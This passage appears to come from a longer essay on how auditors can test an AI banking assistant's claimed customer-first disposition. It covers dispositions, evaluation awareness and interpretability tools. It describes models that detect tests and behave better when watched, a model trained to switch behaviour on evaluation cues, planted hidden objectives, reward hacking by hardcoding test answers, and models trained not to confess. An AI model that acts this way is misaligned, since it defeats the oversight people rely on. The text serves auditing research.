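If the assistant recommends the 2.5% account to a customer who would plainly do better with the other one, that single failure disproves the claim that it always puts the customer first, however many other tests it passed. The auditor should record the exact input, the product version, the settings and how often the failure recurred when she repeated the input. To show that the bank's financial interest caused the failure, she also needs a control, such as the same question with the two margins swapped. The bank may then fix the fault and ask for a retest, which needs new questions in case the developers trained on the old ones.

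She also produces a rate over a set of inputs, which she describes well enough for someone else to draw a similar set. She might report: "Version 3.2 of the assistant, using the bank's own settings, answered 3,000 questions drawn at random from April's retail savings conversations. In nine cases (0.3%, 95% interval 0.16% to 0.57%), it recommended an account that would earn the customer less than another available account with the same conditions. Two people checked every flagged answer and 300 of the others."

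## Testing whether a tendency holds when circumstances change

The assistant's failure rate of 0.3% on April's savings questions measures how it handles questions like those. The bank also wants to know how the assistant will behave in June, when customers will ask about an account launched in May and the assistant will be working from new instructions. Anyone who reads that the assistant "puts the customer's interest before the seller's" will take the claim to cover June as well, and only the dispositional standard fits that reading.

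On the simplest philosophical account of dispositions, the simple conditional analysis, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. A sugar lump is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Likewise, if the assistant would recommend the better account when a customer asked, it is disposed to do so. The analysis suggests that the auditor can test for a disposition by bringing about C and seeing whether M follows. Philosophers have found cases where this test gives the wrong answer, and AI products contain close counterparts of those cases.

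### Finks, masks and mimics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects the main cases. C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to an "electro-fink", a device that makes the wire live when it senses that a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if something touched it, so the simple analysis counts it as live, although it is dead. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. A bank has something like an electro-fink if its software switches from a cheap model to a more careful one whenever a customer asks for a recommendation. It has the reverse kind if the same question makes the software add this month's promotions to the model's instructions, so that a model that would have advised fairly promotes the bank's products instead.

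Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described cases in which a disposition remains but something blocks its effect. A fragile glass in good packing would not break if someone struck it. Johnston calls the packing a masker. A filter that deletes every recommendation of the 2.5% account works the same way. The model still tends to favour the bank, and this will show once someone turns the filter off.

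A mimic produces the usual effect of a disposition in something that lacks the disposition. In David Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and the Hater of Styrofoam hears it and comes to tear the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, suppose an employee reads the assistant's drafts and swaps in the better account wherever the assistant has chosen the worse one. Customers then get the advice that a customer-first assistant would give, but they get it because of the employee's conscience.

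It can be unclear which thing has the disposition. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis considers a disc that would cause him a sensation of yellow if the two came together. We can say that the disc is disposed to influence him or that he is disposed to respond to it, and in simple cases the choice makes no difference. In a finkish case, the meeting might change him, the disc or both. An assistant that keeps notes on each customer is somewhat similar, because by the tenth message it is not quite the same system that received the first.

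Some philosophers defend the simple analysis by specifying the circumstances more strictly. Choi and Gundersen hold that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing, which is a different disposition. *Teleological Dispositions* argues that this is unconvincing because it doesn't explain why so many people see a counterexample here. Lewis instead revised the analysis to require that the object have an intrinsic property B such that, if C came about and the object kept B for long enough, C and B would jointly cause it to do M. This handles the wire but has trouble with the packed glass. An auditor who adopted it would also have to find B, and doing so would already meet much of the mechanistic standard. *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021) concludes that no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily.

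The two sides agree about what the glass will do in its packing and out of it, but disagree about which of these facts the word "fragile" describes. An auditor doesn't need to settle that disagreement. If she states whether her claim covers version 3.2 with the filter running or the model without it, a reader knows what to expect.

Manley and Wasserman's account comes closest to what the auditor needs. They hold that an object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the fully specific cases of C. A fragile glass would break in most of the ways someone could strike it, even if packing would protect it in a few. Critics reply that nobody knows how to weigh infinitely many possible cases against each other. The auditor can answer this in practice, because the distribution D supplies the weights and ε fixes the proportion.

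The auditor can't replace the range with a phrase like "under normal conditions". When philosophers added such a clause to the simple analysis, critics objected that it made the claim empty, because it then meant only that the glass would break if struck, unless it didn't. An audit becomes empty in the same way if the bank is allowed to call each failure abnormal after seeing it. The exclusions, such as hours when the rate-lookup tool is down, must therefore be written down before the tests start.

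### Finding where the tendency breaks

Once the auditor has written down the range, she looks for cases within it where the tendency fails. The cleanest way is to change one thing at a time. Suppose she suspects that the bank's margin affects the advice. She sends each of 500 savings questions twice, the second time swapping the margins of the two accounts in the product list and changing nothing else. The recommendation stays the same in 475 pairs. In 20 it switches to the account that now earns the bank more, and in five it switches to the one that now earns it less.

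If the margin made no difference, a change would be equally likely in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4% of the time. The estimated effect is (20 − 5)/500, or 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 5. She should also send some questions twice with no change at all, to learn how often the answer flips by itself. (Matched pairs of this kind can matter as legal evidence too.)

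Changing one factor at a time misses combinations. The models in the secret-loyalty audit behaved normally unless the politician and the extreme intent appeared together, so varying either alone would have revealed nothing. Testing every combination of ten yes-or-no factors requires 1,024 versions of each question, compared with 11 for changing one at a time. Testing the 45 pairs of factors is a compromise that catches any condition combining two of the ten factors.

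Next she fits a regression like Freedman and Toni's to the choices. For two accounts she might write

logit(p) = β₀ + β_r r + β_m m

where p is the probability that the assistant recommends the first account, r is how much more that account earns the customer in pounds, and m is how much more it earns the bank. Suppose β_r comes out at 0.06 and β_m at 0.006. A pound for the customer then counts ten times as much as a pound for the bank, and the £150 advantage of the 4% account would take a margin of £1,500 on the other side to cancel. No savings account of this size has such a margin, but a pension transfer might. The fitted weights therefore suggest where the tendency would break, and she can go there and check. Until she does, the £1,500 is an extrapolation from cases with much smaller margins.

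She also has to predict choices that she didn't use to fit the model. Predicting answers to new but similar questions is a fairly easy test. A harder and more informative test is to leave out all questions from one group, such as customers over eighty, when fitting the model, and then predict how the assistant answers them. If the predictions hold for every group except one, she has found a condition under which the assistant behaves differently.

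### Stated and revealed priorities

Asking the assistant what matters to it would be much quicker than fitting a model to its choices, but the answer gives its stated priorities, while the model's weights describe its revealed ones. Freedman and Toni's experiment shows how far the two agree in a single decision. Their regression predicted 80.4% of new choices between drugs, policies and software packages.

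They code low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1, so that option A's advantage on an attribute, d, runs from −2 to 2. Each attribute contributes βd to the preference for A. The driving attribute is the one that contributes most towards the option the regression predicts. Here is an invented example with β₀ = 0:

| Attribute | Weight β | A's advantage d | Contribution βd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | +1 | +1.2 |
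| Safety | 0.9 | −2 | −1.8 |
| Durability | 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Adherence | 0.3 | +1 | +0.3 |

The contributions add up to 0.2, which gives A a probability of 55%, so the regression predicts A. The driver is efficacy. Safety has the largest contribution, but it counts against A and so can't explain why the model would choose A.

The weights improve these predictions. A rule that weighted all four attributes equally was 11% less accurate, and one that only counted the attributes on which each option was better was 17% less accurate. Accuracy also varied widely around the average, from 89% for GPT-5-mini with reasoning on the policy problems to 65% for the reasoning version of Ministral on software.

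The models named this driver only 61.0% of the time, partly because of how the answers were scored. Freedman and Toni define the driver by the option that the regression predicts, but the model chose the other option about a fifth of the time. In those cases, a model that explains its choice by naming something in favour of it can't match the driver, so its highest possible score was about 80%. The models' score was about three-quarters of that maximum.

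Disagreement was more common in close calls. In a separate analysis, Freedman and Toni inferred the driver from the option the model actually chose. The stated and inferred drivers differed in 42% of cases when the two largest contributions were nearly equal, and still differed in 11% when one attribute contributed much more than the rest.

Freedman and Toni also tested which account was right when the regression and the model named different attributes as the driver of a choice. Across 314 such cases, removing the attribute inferred by the regression from the problem changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, and removing the one the model had named changed it 36.0% of the time. Some choices would have changed anyway, because two answers to reordered or repeated versions of the same problem agreed only 73% of the time. But that noise should affect both figures about equally, so the gap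 is good evidence that the regression was the better guide.

Reasoning before answering improved the self-reports of the two GPT-5 models and of Qwen3 in all three subject areas, but the reasoning version of Ministral did worse than the ordinary one in all three. The researchers also asked the model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was. These scores were more consistent across runs than the models' direct answers but identified the driver no more often (61.3%), so getting the same explanation every time doesn't show an auditor that it is accurate.

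Freedman and Toni cite two earlier comparisons, by Gu and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues, that also found models' stated values diverging from their choices. An auditor can sensibly use a self-report as a list of factors to test. If the assistant says it made a recommendation because the customer needs quick access to her money, the auditor can remove that need from the question and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the explanation was probably wrong for that case.

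### Changing how a fact reaches the system

An assistant may treat an eighty-year-old well when she gives her age and less well when she mentions that she left school in 1962. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested for this kind of difference using race, religion and gender. They took 100 everyday moral dilemmas, each with two options, and had people mark which option was better for the person described. They then gave each model every dilemma in three forms. The neutral form included no demographic information. The direct form stated it as a label, such as "woman, Hispanic". In the puzzled form, the model had to work out the same facts from clues, such as that A and B have the same gender and that exactly two people are Asian.

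They counted how often learning who the person was changed the model's decision from the neutral one. The in-favour rate is the share of decisions that switched to the person's benefit, among those that had gone against her. The against rate is the share that switched away from her benefit, among those that had gone her way. Subtracting the second from the first gives the net bias, and

Cue Visibility Gap = net bias with the label − net bias with the puzzle

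A positive gap means that the model is more favourable to a group when the label is explicit. For women, Ministral 8B had a net bias of +7.4 points with the label and −5.8 with the puzzle, a gap of 13.2. GPT-4o had a net bias of −1.1 with the label and +6.8 with the puzzle, a gap of −7.9.

Across the 13 models in the main analysis, hiding the label raised the against rate on the hardest puzzles by 4.4 percentage points, from about 10% to about 15%. The in-favour rate rose by only 0.9 points. Shafiei and colleagues call the against decisions harmful, meaning worse for the person described, though some may be correct because some of those people are in the wrong. They call the pattern performative compliance, meaning that a model is fairer when the question looks like a fairness test than when it doesn't.

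Misreading the puzzles can't explain much of the shift, because almost every readable solution was correct and excluding the errors changed nothing. The effort of solving them could explain more. Shafiei and colleagues tested this with a control puzzle that kept the logical work but removed the demographic facts. They found that effort accounted for most of the gap in the smaller open models, but not in the frontier models. When first names conveyed identity instead, most models shifted in the same direction as they had with the puzzles, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to logic problems.

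The finding is also less uniform than the average suggests, since three models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-235B) generally shifted the other way. The most consistent result was for women, where 11 of 13 models became less favourable. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 2% of the time, which is weak evidence when eight groups are examined. Compared with the neutral form, the label made the models favour women and non-binary people by about three points on average, while the puzzle produced a net bias slightly below zero. The puzzle therefore brought those averages closer to the neutral decision, even though more individual decisions changed.

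The experiment does establish that the way a fact is presented can change a decision, and that a test using only labels can't detect this. The bank's auditor can use the same method without the logic puzzles. She might write "my husband died in March" in one version and "the account used to be in both our names" in the other, check that the assistant interprets both correctly, and compare the recommendations. Shafiei and colleagues leave open whether a difference in the recommendations predicts what happens with real customers, whose circumstances emerge over a long conversation.

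### Whether the system can tell a test from real use

Martin's electro-fink makes the wire conduct whenever it is touched, so the wire works for anyone who needs it. A device that responded only to an electrician's tester would be far more dangerous, because the wire would pass every inspection but fail to conduct for anyone else. Evaluation awareness could make an AI system behave like that wire, and the system may have learned to distinguish tests from ordinary use in training, without anyone adding a mechanism for it. A model that believes it is in a simulation may also behave worse than usual, because it concludes that its actions there have no consequences.

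Recent models can often recognise a test when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether an end-user or an evaluator would use the output, and scored the transcript by the share of answers pointing to a test. Their summary statistic, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

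According to Li and colleagues, the first systematic measurement was by Needham and colleagues in 2025, who reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. These scores can't be compared with those from the newer benchmark, which uses different transcripts and questions. Using a fixed set of questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08. Differences in which model wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, since every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike. An auditor who mixed tests and real conversations from different systems could therefore end up measuring whether a model recognises another model's style.

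These models also often mistake real use for a test. When six of them judged real coding sessions, about half of their answers indicated a test. A system that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would therefore also behave well with many real users.

None of this shows how often a model considers, unprompted, whether it is being tested. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on how often this happens, assuming that the question doesn't suggest the idea and that the model answers honestly. For spontaneous remarks, they cite Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being in an evaluation in up to a third of some test runs. They also cite Anthropic, which reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that don't reason in writing make them less than 1% of the time, but the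 absence of a remark is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to an audit only if it changes how the model behaves. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. The paper also argues that evaluation awareness is probably several partly related properties, so a score on one measure may not carry over to another.

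A small calculation shows how much imperfect recognition would distort a failure rate. Suppose the assistant never fails when it suspects a test, and otherwise fails at a rate q. It recognises a share s of tests and mistakes a share f of real conversations for tests. Its failure rate is then (1 − s)q in tests and (1 − f)q in real use, so the second is larger by a factor of

(1 − f) / (1 − s)

If an assistant recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real use for tests, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.88 allows, a behaviour could be 4 times as common with customers as in tests. An upper bound of 0.1%, from 3,000 tests in which the behaviour never appeared, would then become 0.4% for customers. If the assistant recognised 99% of tests with the same rate of false alarms, the behaviour could be 80 times as common with customers. These are worst cases, because they assume that the assistant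 makes full use of its ability to detect tests.

The auditor can estimate s and f for her own tests by mixing them with real conversations from the bank's logs and asking the underlying model which are which. Making tests out of real conversations should help, but only partly. Li and colleagues removed the last few messages from real transcripts and had the model under study write new ones. Even replacing nine messages did not remove the original author's influence on the scores.

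### What Santos-Grueiro's theorem proves

If the system recognised every test, s would be 1 and no number of tests would reveal a failure. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this situation into a theorem. An "alignment hypothesis" here is any complete account of how the system would behave in every possible interaction. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees the system's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
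- The possible hypotheses include ones on which behaviour depends on cues about whether a test is under way.
- At least two hypotheses agree on everything the evaluator can see and disagree elsewhere.

So no behavioural test of that kind can determine which of the two hypotheses is true. The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of each evaluator message and each system reply, given the conversation so far and the cues present, averaged over the cues. The evaluator follows the same protocol under both hypotheses, and by assumption the system's replies have the same probabilities too. Every possible record is therefore equally likely under both, and no analysis of the records can favour either one.

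A toy simulation illustrates the result. An agent has to cross a grid past deadly lava. Blue guardrails always mark the bridge in tests, but are missing half the time in real use. One agent avoids the lava whether or not it sees guardrails, and another takes a risky short cut when it sees few of them. Over 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In real use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

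Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to switch, outputting the label "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced deployment. It did so every time on new questions. When he reworded the instructions, the switch stopped working. The model gave the "refuse" label in 32% of cases under reworded evaluation instructions and 35% under reworded deployment instructions, and mostly produced no valid label. The experiment shows that such a model can exist, but it doesn't measure how often one arises by accident. The brittleness may be the more useful result for an auditor, because it suggests that rewording anything that might identify a test is an easy way to expose a crude switch.

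More useful still is a bound in the same paper on how far behaviour in tests and in real use can differ. Let R be the setting (test or real use, taken as equally likely), Z everything the system can observe, and A its action. The system can react to the setting only through what it observes, so its actions can't carry more information about R than Z does. In symbols, I(A;R) ≤ I(Z;R), where I stands for mutual information. Combining this with a standard inequality between information and probability gives

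V ≤ √(2 I(Z;R))

V is the largest difference between the probability of any set of actions in tests and its probability in real use. Information is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats. If cues carry 0.02 nats of information about whether an assistant is being tested, V can be as large as √(2 × 0.02), or 0.20. An assistant that fails in 0.1% of tests might then fail 20.1% of the time with customers.

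The bound is hard to use as a guarantee. To guarantee a gap below a tenth of a percentage point, the auditor would have to show that the cues carry less than 0.0000005 nats of information. At 0.5 nats or more, the bound allows any gap. Between these values, it can be close to the largest possible gap. For example, if the system's only cue is a signal that is right 80% of the time in each setting, the cue carries 0.19 nats and the bound is 62 percentage points, while the largest possible gap is 60.

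A detection experiment like Li and colleagues' gives only a minimum for how much information a model has about the setting, because the model might do better with other questions or might be hiding some of that information. The bound requires a maximum. About the only way to get one is to draw test inputs from the same source as customers' messages and send them to the assistant by the same route, which makes both I(Z;R) and the gap zero. The bound is therefore a reason to make tests indistinguishable from real use before making more of them.

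### Is this just the ordinary problem of induction?

One could reply that none of this is unique to AI, since every finite set of observations is compatible with hypotheses that disagree about the next one. Engineers have tested only finitely many steel beams, and their results are compatible with steel being strong only on the days when they test it, but people still build bridges with it.

This objection to the theorem seems right. The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which holds for steel as well as for language models. Santos-Grueiro accepts that similar results are familiar in statistics and the philosophy of science. He answers that testing an AI influences the behaviour being measured, so more data from the same kind of test doesn't help. That difference is important, but the proof doesn't depend on it, since two systems that ignored all cues and differed only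 on questions outside the test set would be equally indistinguishable.

If two hypotheses predict the same test results, the tests leave their relative odds unchanged. How seriously to take the hypothesis that something behaves differently when tested therefore depends on how likely it was before the tests. For steel the odds are negligible, because steel has no mechanism for responding to when engineers test it. They are not negligible for an AI system, because current models can often tell tests from ordinary use, and training rewards good behaviour in settings that may well resemble tests. It would be reckless to ignore the possibility that an AI system behaves better in tests, though neither fact shows that any particular assistant does.

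Random sampling, the usual way to support generalisations from limited observations, also becomes less reliable. It lets a pollster generalise from 1,000 voters to millions because being in the sample doesn't change how anyone votes. If the assistant can detect the sampling, its answers to randomly chosen questions are no longer a random sample of its behaviour. Hygiene inspectors face the same problem with restaurants, so they arrive unannounced.

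A bank can come closest to an unannounced visit by scoring conversations that customers have already had. The assistant may have mistaken some of them for tests, but it will have done so at the rate customers experience, so the 3/ε rule applies without correction. However, any harm has already happened, the customers the auditor worries about most may not have written in, and nobody can swap the margins afterwards. She therefore also needs her own tests, and she can compare the results where the two overlap. Suppose the assistant fails in three of 3,000 tests and in 12 of 3,000 live conversations on the same topics. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least that large would occur about 4% of the time. This would be some evidence that the assistant treats customers differently, but it would not show why, since real customers also write longer and messier messages than auditors do.

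## Examining the internal computation behind a choice

The model's internal activity may help explain why an assistant fails more often with customers than in tests. It may also help identify which goal produces the assistant's choices. Testing alone can't do this, because even a complete list of what the assistant would do in every possible conversation wouldn't show which goal was responsible.

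### One pattern of behaviour, several goals

A policy specifies what a system does in every situation. Suppose that a reward function R gives each available action a score for how well it serves some goal, and that a planner p turns the scores into a choice. The policy π is then

π = p(R)

and an auditor who knows π exactly still has one equation with two unknowns. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same policy. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that the problem gets worse when the planner is unknown too.

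Take a customer with £10,000 and an assistant that can recommend either the 4% account or the 2.5% account. The bank earns £50 a year on the first and £200 on the second. Here are three ways in which the assistant might arrive at its recommendation:

| What drives the choice | Score for the 4% account | Score for the 2.5% account |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's gain | 400 | 250 |
| The bank's profit, plus a fixed assumption that compliance staff read every conversation and bad advice costs the bank a £500 fine | 50 | 200 − 500 = −300 |
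| No goal, only a stored rule to name the 4% account | 0 | 0 |

All three recommend the 4% account. The second assistant will give good advice in every conversation as long as the fine it imagines is larger than any margin, and if that assumption never varies, nothing a customer types can expose it. But if later training corrected the assumption, the second assistant would start recommending the 2.5% account, while the first would keep recommending the 4% account.

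The general result also allows stranger rival explanations. A planner that picks the lowest score produces the same policy from the reversed scores, −R, and a planner that ignores scores and follows a fixed rule produces it from any R. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help much, since reversing two signs hardly makes an explanation longer. Some of these rivals are harmless. An assistant that scores each account by what the customer loses and picks the lowest score still puts the customer first, just described differently, unlike the seller with the imaginary fine.

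Internal evidence could separate the three assistants in the table. If the auditor found the internal quantity that represents the fine and removed it, the second assistant would switch to the 2.5% account and the others wouldn't. Changing only the customer's cost would not be enough, because it would also affect the second assistant by changing which advice counts as bad. Santos-Grueiro, whose theorem concerns untested behaviour, also concludes that verifying a system's alignment requires information beyond its inputs and outputs.

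### From the value claim to an intervention

The auditor should write down what she expects before she examines the computation. Suppose she claims that the assistant calculates G, how much more the first account earns the customer than the second, and recommends the first account whenever G is positive. Then changing the internal quantity for G should change the recommendation. She now has to test quantities like the imagined fine as well as the bank's margin. Answers to unrelated questions should stay the same in all these tests.

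Next she looks for the quantity. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called an activation and written h.

A linear probe is the simplest tool for searching a model's activations. The auditor records the activations h for 2,000 questions with known values of G, then fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b comes as close to G as possible. If the probe also works on questions she held back, the activations contain information about G, though the model may not use it. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which simple probes detected models with planted backdoors, meaning bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. They consider it an open question whether probes would work on models trained to evade detection.

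A sparse autoencoder doesn't require the auditor to know what she is looking for. Training gives it a large dictionary of directions dᵢ, called features, and it approximates each activation as a sum

h ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ

in which nearly all the fᵢ are zero. A person or another model then names each feature after reading passages where it is strongly active. The names are guesses, so a feature labelled "account fees" might really respond to any small sum of money.

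Other methods put activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation h into a short text z, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from z alone. Training reduces the average of

‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt activation. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so an explanation counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The trained systems recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be true, and the explanations often contained false details. For instance, given a passage about a historical dynasty, one might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The researchers found that the general theme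 was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens.

Once she has a candidate, the auditor intervenes on it. In an interchange intervention, she runs the assistant on a base conversation b and a source conversation s, which might be identical except that the two accounts' rates are swapped. She then runs b again, but replaces the candidate quantity Z with the value it had in s. If Z really carries G, the assistant should now recommend the other account, although the text in front of it still lists the original rates. Over N such pairs, interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of interventions whose effect matches the hypothesis:

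IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[S(bᵢ; Z ← Z(sᵢ)) = H(bᵢ; G ← G(sᵢ))]

S is the assistant's recommendation after the replacement, H is the recommendation the hypothesis predicts, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise.

A hypothesis can score highly even if the quantity it identifies has no influence on the recommendation. Suppose it predicts a changed recommendation in only 40 of 400 pairs. Replacing a quantity with no influence would leave all 400 recommendations unchanged, which matches the prediction in the other 360 pairs and scores 90%. The auditor should report the pairs where she expects a change separately from the rest. She should also make replacements of the same size in unrelated directions, because any large enough disturbance can change an answer. Finally, she should repeat the test in new circumstances, because a quantity that controls savings advice may have no effect on advice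 about loans.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". An explanation of the model's activation at the end of that line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd. This is good evidence that the plan influences the rhyme, but it doesn't show that the explanation captured the whole plan.

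### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced another way of reading activations as words. An older method, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer into a prediction of the next word. This works badly in early layers, which seem to encode information differently. The new method, the Jacobian lens, first estimates how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer at the same token and later ones:

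J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

The average covers token positions and a thousand varied prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the usual last step gives a ranked list of words that such an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many contexts picks out concepts the model is generally ready to mention, rather than ones it happens to mention in a single text.

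Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few of them. They can also intervene in the J-space by swapping an activation's coordinates along two of the directions and leaving the rest unchanged. In one of Anthropic's examples, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. A value might work the same way, with one quantity that represents the customer's gain influencing advice on savings, loans and pensions.

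An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes unusually close to testing a value. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations also improved, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens readings for those conversations. Removing the corresponding representations largely reversed the improvement, which is evidence that they helped cause it. But the researchers had trained the model to state these principles, so the experiment doesn't establish how often an ordinary model's good conduct depends on similar representations.

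The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, although extensions can handle some phrases, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. When the J-space was suppressed, models still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts, but did poorly at complex reasoning. An auditor who used only this lens could therefore miss an automatic bias, such as a habit of recommending whichever product comes first in the list.

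### Do internal tools find what other methods miss?

Researchers usually test auditing tools on model organisms, which are models whose flaws they already know. In the best-known trial, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its flaw, and three found it. Lamerton and Roger report that the objective could be recovered with sparse autoencoders but not by asking the model directly.

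Four teams and one model are too few to show how much the internal tools contributed. Access to the training data seems to have mattered as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had automated agents audit the same model, and the agents that could read activations as text did better than the others. They could also succeed without the training data, which earlier agents had not done.

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They installed each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. Combining these gave 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each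 set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

An agent that could only chat with the target model succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, and they raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. Each used a second model to write many varied prompts. In the best one, the target model continued raw text outside the usual conversation format.

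The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest quarter of the models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On the models with stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders did well in one case, a model sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified the scepticism in one of 16 runs using chat alone, in eight with autoencoders, and in 15 with a black-box tool. None of the internal tools helped the agent find the bias towards Anthropic's researchers, but with another black-box tool it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

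Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents can fail to use the right clue when a tool produces it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agents asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a better investigator might have done more with the same clues.

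In a comparison like this, an internal tool can get credit for something the auditor could have learned by asking the model. To prevent this, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used between one and four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation that cited other facts, and some learned no explanation. An AI investigator saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict new ones. The table shows the percentage it got right.

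| What the investigator had | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the model's continuation after "because" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus the logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Computer search over decision trees, no internal access | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

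When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. When it gave no explanation or a false one, the best tool was relevance patching, which estimates how strongly each part of the input pushes the model towards yes or no. Relevance patching scored four to five points higher than the ten decisions alone. The other internal tools in the table made almost no difference. The method in the last row used only the ten decisions and the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, but with false explanations it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. Careful analysis of behaviour can evidently do nearly as well as the best internal tool if the auditor knows what form the rule takes.

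Zhong and colleagues also examined what the tools were measuring. With relevance patching, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in its importance score. With the logit lens, rule membership explained 2% of the variation, while the identity of the fact explained 47%. The lens mostly detected what the text was about, not what the model did with it. If the bank's assistant strongly represents "margin", that may only be because the product list has a margin column.

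*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that, unlike those of the models above, nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30. The researchers collected many such experiments and asked models from three companies to predict the outcomes from the original transcript, with or without tools for examining the original model's internals. The tools were sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None of them improved the predictions of any company's model. The finding is more persuasive because all four researchers had helped develop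 activation oracles.

One suggested reason for the contrast with earlier audits is that planted behaviour often shows up in activations as something foreign to the conversation, such as a secret word nobody has mentioned, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary feature of the conversation. The tools generally picked up both that feature and the behaviour, but only 0.6% of the relevant natural language explanations stated that one caused the other.

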